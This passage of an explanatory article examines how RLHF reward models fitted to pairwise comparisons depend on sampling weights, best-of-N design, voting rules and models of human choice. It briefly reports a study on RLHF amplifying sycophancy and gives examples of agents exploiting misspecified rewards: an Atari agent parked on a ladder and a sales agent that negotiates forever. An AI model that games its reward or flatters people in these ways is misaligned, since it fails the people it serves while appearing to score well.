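the average, over the comparison distribution, of KL(ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

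where σ is the logistic function and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the observed and the predicted chance that y wins. Training thus finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, and each pair counts in proportion to its frequency. When an exact fit exists, every divergence can be zero and the weights drop out, as before. Otherwise the weights decide which pairs the reward fits well and which it fits badly.

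*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives a test for whether scores can fit the comparisons exactly: the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 73% to 27%, or log-odds of about 1, perhaps because the difference between A and C is harder to notice than its size would suggest. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores fit exactly. The comparisons through B require a gap of 2 between A and C, but the direct comparison requires a gap of 1. The best compromise depends on which comparisons the laboratory asks people to make most often.

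| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Fitted gap between A and B, and between B and C | Fitted gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| One third each | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.53 | 1.07 |

With a penalty of β = 0.5, training on the first of these rewards multiplies the odds of A over C by about 32, while training on the last multiplies them by about 8. The people and their answers to every question are the same in both cases. The order of A, B and C also stays the same here, but the next section shows that the weights can change it when choices conflict more strongly.

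Different preferences can also lead to the same reward. In a simulation with 16 possible responses to each prompt, Pukdee and colleagues started with preferences that fitted the Bradley–Terry model. They then altered these preferences in loops of three responses, making A slightly more likely to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, in a way that kept the best-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned reward was below 0.1 for both the original and the altered preferences. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

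Real choices depart from an exact fit by different amounts depending on what people compare. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tests votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two language models and where each model, not each answer, has a score. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The test rejects an exact fit (p = 0.008), although the evidence weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. The best scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, so a different selection of pairs could probably not have changed them much. But each vote share averages over many prompts and answers, and individual answers may fit less well.

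### Winners and losers from different sources

So far, a person has looked at two answers and picked one. Developers often skip this step by generating the winner with one procedure and the loser with another. If the two draws are independent, with probabilities p₊ for winners and p₋ for losers, the odds that y beats y′ in the data are

[p₊(y) × p₋(y′)] / [p₊(y′) × p₋(y)].

Nothing cancels this time, because an answer's probability of appearing as a winner differs from its probability of appearing as a loser. Taking logarithms splits the expression into a term for y minus the same term for y′, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry form. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is

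r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

up to a constant for each prompt. An answer scores well if it is more typical of the winners' source than of the losers'.

Suppose a strong model writes the winning answer in every pair and a weak model writes the losing one. The strong model uses bullet points in half of its answers and the weak model in a fifth, and we ignore all other differences. When exactly one answer in a pair has bullet points, it is the winner 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all pairs, against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The reward for bullet points is therefore ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the same as if 80% of people had said they preferred them, even though nobody expressed a preference.

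*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trains a model to prefer a stronger teacher model's answers to a weaker one's. The weaker teacher is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, so some pairs are labeled the wrong way round. The paper proves that training on such data still improves a simple classifier if the preferred answers are correct more often than the rejected ones. The developers of the open language model Olmo 3 adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse, but pairing those answers with deliberately poorer ones gave a useful training signal.

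Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation, which applies the logistic loss to the policy and needs no separate reward model. The policy still has an implicit reward, β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which is also a log ratio of two densities. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether relying on a single pair of generators does harm. Preference training improved results by an average of 0.79% over seven benchmarks with several pairs of generators, and by 0.55% with a typical single pair. The difference is small, but these benchmarks mostly check for correct answers, so they would hardly detect a learned preference for bullet points.

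Pukdee and colleagues also proved the converse, that any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from independent draws of winners and losers. A developer who wants a particular reward r can pick any distribution of losers, make each answer e^r times as common among the winners as among the losers (after adjusting r by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one), and recover r by training. A good fit is therefore no evidence that anyone compared the answers. A bad fit can also come from how the pairs were made. If a developer makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may then be unsuitable.

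### Margin and connectivity

Many sampling schemes lead to the same reward with unlimited comparisons, but with a limited number, some get much closer to it than others. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to two quantities. The *margin* is the gap in the target reward between two answers. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the learned reward ranks the two answers correctly.

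*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons constrain the gaps that matter in the test. In its general form it is the smallest possible value, over all pairs of candidate rewards f and g, of

E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

where Δf is the gap that f gives to the two answers in a comparison, and the averages run over training and test comparisons. A low value means that two rewards can nearly agree on everything in the training data and still disagree in the test.

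For the laboratory that showed people only differences in accuracy, connectivity is zero. Two rewards that differ only in their weight on length predict the same results for all of its comparisons, but different results for any test pair that differs in length. Suppose the laboratory lets 1% of its pairs differ by one unit of length, while the other 99% differ by one unit of accuracy, and that test pairs are half of each kind. Connectivity rises to 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the mean squared error on test pairs can be up to 50 times the error on training pairs. More comparisons reduce both errors, but a training mix closer to the test mix would reduce the multiplier.

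In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied the source of the losers and adjusted the winners to keep the target reward the same. Connectivity was about 3.3 when losers were drawn equally from all responses. It fell to 0.03 when the losers were nearly always poor responses and to 0.006 when they were nearly always good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

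They then used four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They fitted a separate linear reward for each dataset, using 10,000 pairs and the internal representations of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average margin of the learned reward | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
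|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The accuracy of the same model, trained on the same number of comparisons, thus varied by eight percentage points depending on the source of the data. Pukdee and colleagues attribute SHP's lead over the two safety datasets to connectivity, and UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to margin. The explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF, yet the model trained on it does slightly better. The datasets also differ in who judged the answers and by what standard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of pairs as the simulation did. Connectivity would be 1 if training and test pairs had the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity to its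 own test set is only 0.0009, because the measure reflects only the worst-covered difference among a great many. The correct answers in the test came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so 82.2% measures agreement with that model.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) applies these results to a common way of building a dataset. A developer samples N answers to a prompt from a base distribution, usually the output of a language model, and a judge picks the best one. The judge is perfectly consistent and follows a hidden true reward.

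The case with an exact solution is the one where the loser is a fresh, independent draw from the base distribution. Let F be the probability that a random answer is no better than y, and F⁻ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is y with probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ, since all N must be no better than y and at least one must be y itself. The base probability of y is F − F⁻. For N = 2, the ratio of the two is F + F⁻, so the learned reward is

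r(y) = ln(F + F⁻) + constant.

The true reward affects the learned reward only through the order of the answers. Take three answers, worst, middle and best, each with a base probability of one third. The values of F + F⁻ are 1/3, 1 and 5/3, so the gap in learned reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from worst to middle and ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 from middle to best. If the base probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the values are 0.1, 1 and 1.9, and the gaps grow to 2.30 and 0.64, even though the judge's opinion of the answers is the same. The ranking is still correct, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always is in this setting.

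The rule for choosing losers matters as much. Pukdee and colleagues also solve the case where the loser is the worst of N fresh draws.

| Base probabilities (worst, middle, best) | Source of the loser | Gap, worst to middle | Gap, middle to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | One fresh draw | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | One fresh draw | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Worst of two fresh draws | 1.61 | 1.61 |
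| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Worst of two fresh draws | 2.94 | 2.94 |

Perfect choices reveal only order, but a judge who never makes a mistake can still produce finite reward gaps because the sampling introduces mistakes. The judge never sees the fresh loser, which is sometimes better than the winner. With equal base probabilities and one fresh draw, the best answer is recorded as beating the middle one five times for every three times the reverse is recorded, so the gap between them is ln(5/3). The base distribution therefore sets the scale of the reward, as people's errors did in the previous section.

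When no single answer is very probable, the reward is close to (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, so it depends only on an answer's rank among the base model's outputs. With N = 4, moving from the 25th to the 50th percentile adds about 2.1 points, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds about 0.3. The second increase would be just as small if it separated a nearly correct diagnosis from a correct one.

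### When do the strengths matter?

Some uses depend only on the order in which the reward ranks answers. A system that generates several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one behaves identically under all four rewards in the table.

Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model is different, because the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and β = 0.5, policies trained on the rewards in the table give the best answer 71%, 78%, 96% and 99.7% of the time, from the top row to the bottom. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives that the change in how often any behaviour occurs equals the covariance between that behaviour and exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β), both taken under the starting model. Stretching some reward gaps more than others changes this covariance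 even if the ranking of the answers stays the same.

A weak penalty makes small gaps in reward important. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that errors that look minor when a developer fits the reward can grow during policy training. With a penalty weight of β = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 150.

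Strengths also matter when a policy cannot control each answer separately. Suppose it must adopt either a cautious style, which always gives the middle answer, or a bold style, which gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time. With equal base probabilities and one fresh draw for the loser, the middle answer scores 0, the best 0.51 and the worst −1.10. The bold style averages −0.29, so the policy learns to be cautious. If a better base model gives the best answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the best answer scores 1.39 and the other scores stay the same. The bold style then averages 0.14, so the policy learns to be bold, even though neither the true reward nor anyone's attitude to risk has changed.

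### Winners and losers from the same batch

The loser usually comes from the same N answers as the winner. Some developers pick it at random from the remaining answers, and others take the worst. Either way, the judge has compared the winner with every possible loser, so the better answer in any pair wins every time and the preference probabilities are all zero or one.

A larger gap always fits such data better. If nothing limits the scores, there is no best reward, because doubling all the gaps of any reward that ranks the answers correctly lowers the loss. Some feature of the fitting procedure stops the growth, such as a bound on the scores, a penalty or the decision to stop training. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the loss depends on the sampling only through how often each pair appears, and the sampling still matters when something limits the scores.

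Suppose the scores must lie between −1 and 1, and N = 2. Training gives the worst answer a score of −1 and the best a score of 1. If the base probabilities are equal, the middle answer scores 0. If they are 0.3 for the worst, 0.6 for the middle and 0.1 for the best, the middle answer is compared with the worst three times as often as with the best. Training then gains more by separating the middle answer from the worst, so the middle answer's score rises to 0.76. The gaps are now 1.76 and 0.24 instead of 1 and 1, even though the judge's verdict on every pair is the same in both cases.

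When rewards are bounded and N is large, same-batch data give nearly the same result as independent losers. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the average squared difference between the gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 if the loser is a random member of the batch, and shrinks exponentially with N if the loser is the worst member. They leave open what happens at small N, which includes ordinary paired comparison.

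All this assumes a judge who is always consistent. If many people judge two answers from the same source and sometimes disagree, the win rates lie between zero and one, and the sampling probabilities cancel under the Bradley–Terry model, as they did at the start of this section. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often disagreed with one another, so their data were far from the extreme case. A reward model that acts as the judge gives the same verdict every time, so the extreme case describes AI-labelled data better than human-labelled data.

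### Choosing N and the base distribution

Developers can adjust N. Raising it widens the gaps but narrows the range of comparisons. With three equally likely answers and a fresh draw for the loser, going from N = 2 to N = 8 increases the two gaps from 1.10 and 0.51 to 5.54 and 3.21. The share of comparisons between the worst and middle answers falls from 22% to 2%, because the best answer almost always wins. In general, the gaps grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially.

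Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In their simulation, N = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 comparisons, and with 131,072 it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2, though N = 2 needed only half as many generated answers. N = 2 never overtook N = 16 on the real data.

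The base distribution gives more selective control over the reward, because the gap between two answers' scores grows with the probability that the base model gives to answers ranked between them. For safety training, Pukdee and colleagues suggest a base distribution with many mediocre answers, flawed but not dangerous, to widen the gap between harmful and acceptable answers. An engineer who follows this advice partly determines how much worse harmful answers score, but someone examining the finished reward might mistake this gap for a measure of how much people mind the harm.

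The experiments varied the proportions of low-, middle- and high-scoring answers before the pairs were built. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing middle-scoring answers improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The base model was already strong on GSM8K, so adding good answers left fewer pairs that contrasted a plausible mistake with a correct solution. Accuracy here means ranking two answers correctly, and none of the experiments measured whether the size of the gap in reward matched how much people cared about the difference.

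## When people's choices do not fit the assumed model

A reward-learning method is misspecified if people do not choose in the way it assumes, or if its reward model cannot express the reward behind their choices. Training still returns a reward, and Pukdee and colleagues showed that this reward is the closest fit to the data with each pair weighted by its frequency. In the examples so far, changing those frequencies altered the gaps between options but did not change their order. When people disagree with one another, changing the frequencies can also reverse the order.

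### Why the reward follows the win rate

Suppose a laboratory draws both answers in every pair independently from one pool, in which answer z has probability μ(z). Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let every answer have its own score, so that no network ties the scores together. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof of how the best fit then ranks the answers. When the score of y rises slightly, the average loss changes at a rate proportional to

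μ(y) × Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all answers z in the pool. At the best fit this rate is zero for every answer, so

Σ μ(z) P(y over z) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the win rate of y, or how often people prefer it to a random draw from the pool, counting a draw of y itself as half a win. The right side is the win rate the model predicts. It depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate always has a higher score.

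Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda rule. In reward learning, however, an answer counts as an opponent each time the laboratory samples it, whereas each candidate in an election counts only once.

Suppose people rank three answers, A, B and C. From best to worst, 50% rank them A, B, C, 5% rank them B, A, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B. Each person always chooses the answer they rank higher. A then beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If the three answers are sampled equally, and an answer compared with itself counts as winning half the time, A's win rate is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55 and B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60.

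| Share of the pool (A, B, C) | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Fitted reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The laboratory that samples the answers equally learns a reward that ranks B highest, while the one that rarely samples C learns a reward that ranks A highest. With a penalty of β = 0.1, policy training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 9 in the first case and the odds of A over B by about 10 in the second. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help either laboratory.

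B leads whenever C makes up more than about 22% of the pool, because B beats C far more often than A does. A routine technical setting could change C's share. A developer who samples more varied text from a language model will probably also get more poor answers, which help whichever good answer beats them most reliably.

As the previous section showed, none of this can happen if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The order of A and B can change only if A does better against some opponents and B does better against others. The proof also requires the two answers in each comparison to be drawn independently. If some answers are compared mostly with strong opponents and others mostly with weak ones, the fit still matches each answer's win rate in those comparisons, but the win rates no longer determine the ranking.

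It isn't obvious which answer should win. A beats each of the others in a direct vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But 35% of people rank A last and only 10% rank B last, so B is the better compromise. The Borda rule tends to favour answers that few people object to, and its critics say it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that averaging can dilute what a large group strongly wants and smooth away rare but important preferences. It also warns that people who understand the rule can steer the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. In the example, someone who wanted B to win could add more answers like C to the pool, and this would work even if every label were honest.

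Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority. Fitting then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. In this example, that puts A first whatever the sampling weights. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that the standard method respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The majority on a pair may then be one person's choice, so the result offers limited reassurance about the wider population.

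### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different forms, which also changes the weights. Suppose the pool contains A, B and C once each, and B scores highest. The model then adds two paraphrases of B, and people treat all three versions alike. A's win rate is now 57% and each version of B has a win rate of 56%, so A scores highest. B loses its lead because the paraphrases make C rarer and give A more opponents that A usually beats.

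In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if a sufficiently close copy of an existing answer gets nearly the same score as the original, and adding the copy hardly changes any other score. They prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property. Small samples don't cause the failure, because the definition assumes that the win rates in the data equal those in the population.

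Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the pool has answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1), the copy and the original together have a weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, and the resulting fit ranks answers by their win rate under the new weights. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this fit is robust to near-copies if people's rewards change smoothly across the space.

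Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, answers about romance had the highest average reward at first, but answers about art did after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages in both cases. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with real text, but it used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

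The remedy requires someone to define the space and decide which answers are close. In practice, they must choose an embedding (a model that turns each text into a list of numbers), a measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. In the example with A, B and C, the weighted fit would stop paraphrases of B from changing the winner. But the winner would still depend on whether C's weight exceeded 22%, which would now depend on how much of the embedding space lies nearest to C. The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, which requires another decision about similarity.

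### Populations with different rewards

If the ranking by win rate depends on the sampling, perhaps the method should aim for something else. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it should aim for the average of people's rewards. They assume a population with several types of people, each following the Bradley–Terry model with its own reward. In one example, two equally common types judge three answers as follows.

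| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The average reward ranks Y first no matter how often the laboratory samples each answer. Under the standard method, with X and Y sampled equally often, raising Z's share of the pool from 2% to 4% changes the top answer from Y to X. This small change is enough because the population splits almost exactly evenly between X and Y. If the laboratory samples all three answers equally often, making everyone's choices twice as noisy also changes which of X and Y the standard method ranks higher, although it does not change the average reward.

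To test whether this matters outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible responses, from very likely to not at all likely, as the options and estimated a reward for each option in each of three political groups. With equal sampling, the third response had the highest win rate, though it was no group's favourite, while the fourth had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the sampling changed which response had the highest win rate. The groups' disagreement is real, but the rewards come from an assumed model of how people answer surveys, and the respondents never compared the options in pairs.

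A more serious problem with averaging is that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average. Suppose 60% of comparisons favor an answer that opens with a joke over the same answer without it. Everyone might like the joke by 0.4 points and pick that answer 60% of the time. Or 70% of people might like it by 1.8 points and pick it 86% of the time, while the other 30% dislike it by 9 points and almost never pick it, which also gives 60% overall. The average reward for the joke is +0.4 in the first case and about −1.4 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, whatever method a developer uses to estimate the average, the error can be arbitrarily large, even with only two types of people, two answers and unlimited data.

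Knowing which person made each choice can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that under certain conditions two per person are enough to identify the whole mixture of types. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each comparison with another by the same person allows an approximate correction. With labels from every type on every pair, their method recovers the best policy exactly in the limit, but it discards every pair on which the types disagree. They proved that no method that trains the policy directly on comparisons can use those pairs and still be exact. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type, but this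 would be more expensive.

Even if the average were known, using it to measure what people want would still have to be justified, because the Bradley–Terry scale reflects how consistently people choose. The 30% who almost never pick the joke may hate it, or they may dislike it mildly but very consistently. Averaging treats both cases the same, so the people who choose most consistently have the most influence.

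### Choosing the rule openly

Any method for combining conflicting preferences needs some rule, so dependence on a rule is not a fault specific to reward learning. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on people's views of a third. This condition fails when C determines whether A or B ranks higher.

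The alternatives to the Borda rule also have drawbacks. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, learns no reward and looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the example with A, B and C, it would always give A, whatever the sampling weights. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers. It also has a better worst-case guarantee than the standard method. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that the best answer's average reward can exceed that of the standard method's choice by a factor of roughly η or more. For Nash learning, the worst factor is about η/2, which is the best any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.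 But in the example, Nash learning would ignore that 35% of people rank A last.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy should reflect the sizes of the groups in a population, since a policy that always gives one answer cannot express a lack of consensus. In the example, a policy that matched the shares of first choices would give A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. That seems fair for questions of taste, but much less fair if C is dangerous medical advice.

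The reply justifies having a rule, but not leaving the weights to chance. In a standard pipeline, the weights depend on the language model that wrote the answers, its sampling settings and how the developer removed duplicates, and nobody chose these to settle disagreements. A developer could instead choose a reference pool, such as one that gives equal weight to each substantively different answer, publish it, and check whether other reasonable pools produce a different winner. The learned reward would then describe a particular group's choices under a stated rule, much as an election result describes voters' choices under a particular voting system.

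### Errors without disagreement

A misspecified reward model can get preferences wrong even when everyone agrees. Suppose a model can score an answer only by multiplying its length by a learned number. Everyone ranks a ten-line answer first, a one-line answer second and a two-line answer last. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit rewards length, because two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer and involve large differences in length. The model therefore scores the two-line answer above the one-line answer. If nine comparisons in ten were between the two short answers, the best fit would penalise length and put the ten-line answer last.

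*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues that generalises this. For a broad class of loss functions, including the usual one, a learned reward that is linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference in some populations. This cannot happen when each answer's score can be set independently, because the answer everyone prefers also has the higher win rate.

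Some errors do not make the model fit people's choices any worse. The default leanings in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* can cause such errors, for instance if people favour familiar formats. Suppose people would, on reflection, rate answer A 1 point above answer B, but B's familiar format adds 1.5 points to its appeal. People then pick B 62% of the time. If each format adds a fixed amount to an answer's appeal, the Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly and the learned reward is the same however the comparisons are sampled, but it ranks B above A. So a good fit and a stable result do not show that a reward reflects what people would want on reflection.

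### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare clips of behaviour, the standard method assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Their measure is *regret*, the amount by which the clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip is

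V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that an agent can still collect from a given state.

One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a safe position is worth 10, an imminent crash −50 and a scrape −2. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and a regret of 10 − (0 − 50) = 60. The second has a total reward of −2 but no regret, since a scrape was the best possible result. If people chose by summed reward, they would prefer the first clip 88% of the time, but if they chose by regret, they would almost always prefer the second, as most viewers surely would.

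When outcomes are uncertain, regret depends on the action and not on luck, so choices based on regret carry different information from choices based on summed reward. For the tea robot with a discount of 0.6, error-free choices could reveal whether the penalty for a spill was 5, which makes hurrying best, or 20, which makes walking slowly best, if they were based on regret but not if they were based on summed reward. Someone who judges by regret would prefer even a hurried trip that spilt the tea to a slow walk if the penalty were 5, and would prefer the slow walk even to a hurried trip that succeeded if it were 20. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices by regret, with or without noise, always determine which policies are optimal, provided they cover every pair of clips of a given length. With one-step clips, they do so even if the discount is unknown, which choices by summed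 reward cannot do.

To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which each move by a delivery van costs money, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model of choice | Average log loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
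| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does, although neither predicts them very well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Fitting by regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, though both models reached near-optimal driving with large ones.

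The results depended a good deal on which clips people compared. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch, the model's policies did worse than random driving. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks, and fitting it requires an estimate of the best policy for every candidate reward. The difference between the two models largely disappears when people compare single chatbot answers, so it matters mainly for systems that act over many steps.

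### Means learned as ends

A system can also learn to value the wrong things when people consider what will happen after a clip ends. A person may pick vegetables over ice cream for the taste or to stay healthy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when people judge a clip by its rewards plus the future reward they expect from the state in which it ends, while the learning method assumes that they count only the rewards in the clip.

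Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state and end in states s₁ and s₂. The starting state's contribution cancels, so people choose according to V(s₁) − V(s₂), but the method models their choices as depending on r(s₁) − r(s₂). Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value function V plus a constant if all comparisons have this form, link every state to every other and are unlimited in number. The learned reward then measures how promising each state is, but the method treats it as a measure of how good it is to be there.

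The paper's main example has three states and could describe an agent that sells houses. Looking for a buyer costs nothing and takes 15 steps on average. Negotiating costs 1 per step, and the agent can prolong it or close the deal. A sale brings 20, after which the search starts again. An agent that always closes earns about 1.1 per step on average.

| State | True reward | Learned reward (value, with searching set to 0) |
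|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiating | −1 | 16.8 |
| Sale | 20 | 18.9 |

Negotiating forever earns 16.8 per step under the learned reward, while closing deals earns only about 2.1. The trained agent therefore never closes a deal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. A much smaller error can have the same effect. If finding a buyer took 100 steps, the agent would negotiate forever even if the learned reward's only error was giving negotiating +1 instead of −1.

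The agent can collect the value of a promising state repeatedly because this error, unlike potential shaping, does not subtract that value when the agent leaves or stays put.

Whether this happens depends on how long the clips are. One-step clips give the pure value function, while longer ones give a mixture of reward and value. If people compare complete episodes, they have no future reward left to anticipate. Knox and colleagues note that regret and summed reward then predict the same choices, if the episodes start in the same state and the outcomes of actions are certain. Two laboratories that show the same people clips of different lengths could therefore learn different rewards, and the resulting agents might behave differently.

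The best evidence from a trained system comes from a 2018 Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the explanation well, since being on the ladder is promising but earns nothing by itself. However, Marklund and colleagues proved severe failure only for the three-state example, and they expect learned rewards in realistic settings to mix reward and value less neatly.

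### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

If people don't choose as a method assumes, a developer can change the method or try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in the delivery game. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or only reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret. Control groups saw "Which path do you prefer?" or a similar question.

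The table shows how each group's choices moved compared with its control group, and whether the fitted reward led to near-optimal driving more often.

| Intervention | Aim: summed reward | Aim: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Clear shift, better driving | Clear shift, better driving |
| Training in the same game | Clear shift, worse driving | Clear shift, better driving |
| Training in a different game | Clear shift, better driving | No shift, better driving |
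| Rewording the question | Small shift, better driving | Shift too small to be significant, better driving |

The displays involved about 40 people per group and the other interventions only 9 or 10, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Driving was worse after training in summed reward, which shows that people can follow a model closely and still leave the reward undetermined, because the model has the ambiguities described earlier. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question was meant to direct people's attention to where the van would end up, but it shifted them significantly towards judging by regret. Wording clearly affects choices, but designers can't yet reliably predict how.

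Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their underlying reward but not the reward itself. This is plausible in the delivery game. The researchers had taught everyone the payoffs, so they could compare the learned reward with a known answer, and most interventions brought the two closer. A clearer question can improve a measurement, just as a survey gets better answers by asking about last week's spending instead of spending in general.

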